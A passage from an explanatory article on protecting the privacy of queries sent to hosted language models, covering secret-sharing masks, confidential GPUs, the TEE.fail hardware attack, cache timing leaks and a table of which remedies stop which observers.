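4. The isolated machine subtracts 10 × 6 and gets 17, which is the correct value of 3·4 + 5·1.

The isolated machine never has access to the parameter values, 4 and 1. In the researchers' tests, attacks that could recover over 97.5% of the tokens from unmasked data recovered an average of 1.34% from masked data. Masking did not change the model's answers.

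The example also shows a possible weakness. The provider knows the list (1, 2), so it can calculate 2·13 − 25 = 1. The secret number cancels out, and the provider learns that twice the first value minus the second is 1 (2·3 − 5). The full system uses many lists, but always fewer than the number of values in each input, so as described it allows the same kind of calculation. Using more lists would reveal less about the query but give the customer's machine more information about the parameters. The 1.34% figure is good evidence that the system resists the attacks tested, but a provider that designed an attack around the mask might do better. Huang and colleagues also assume that the provider follows the protocol, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels.

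### Trusted hardware in use

Running the whole model inside trusted hardware is much faster than relying on cryptography alone. Zhou and colleagues report that Nvidia's confidential graphics processors add a small overhead, which approaches zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of this overhead comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics processor. At an overhead of 7%, an answer that normally takes 30 seconds would take about 32, compared with hours under secret sharing.

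Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for a user's device. It uses attestation and does not keep data after answering, and Apple publishes the system's software so that outsiders can inspect it. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Customers of other services depend on their provider to offer such protection.

Trusted hardware is harder to protect against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted hardware from Intel and AMD. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, observed the encrypted data, and recovered secret attestation keys. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the researchers showed that this also undermines the checks on Nvidia's confidential graphics processors.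 Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

That exclusion may be reasonable for a customer worried about a remote intruder or a curious administrator. It is much less reassuring for a customer who distrusts the provider as a whole, because the provider owns the building and the machines. Protection then depends on locks, cameras and staff procedures that the customer cannot see.

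### Which remedy stops which observer

| Remedy | Network observer | Other customers | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption | Hides the text, but not sizes or timing | No effect | No effect |
| Padding and batching | Hide part of the pattern | No effect | No effect |
| Separate caches | No effect | Close the cache channel | No effect |
| Zero data retention | No effect | No effect | Prevents later access, if the provider complies |
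| Secret sharing or homomorphic encryption | Sizes and timing may still leak | Identical prompts look different, so a cache cannot match them | Hides the text, under the method's assumptions |
| Trusted hardware | Sizes and timing may still leak | A shared cache still leaks | Hides the text, except from physical attacks and other hardware flaws |

Trusted hardware does not close the cache channel, because it prevents outsiders from reading memory and a cache attacker does not need to. The attacker sends an ordinary request and infers what is cached from how quickly the answer arrives. Attestation would not reveal a fault either, because the machine is running the software it reports. A customer would have to check whether that software keeps a separate cache for each customer, which is possible only if the provider publishes enough of it.

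A dishonest provider whose hardware prevents it from reading a hospital's queries can still open an account on its own service and test guesses about them against a shared cache. It can also record the packets that enter and leave its building. The hospital therefore needs separate caches and padded traffic even when its provider uses trusted hardware.

The clinic can also remove a patient's name and address before submitting a letter, so none of the three observers can obtain them from the query. But it must include the symptoms to get a diagnosis, and a rare combination of symptoms may identify the patient.
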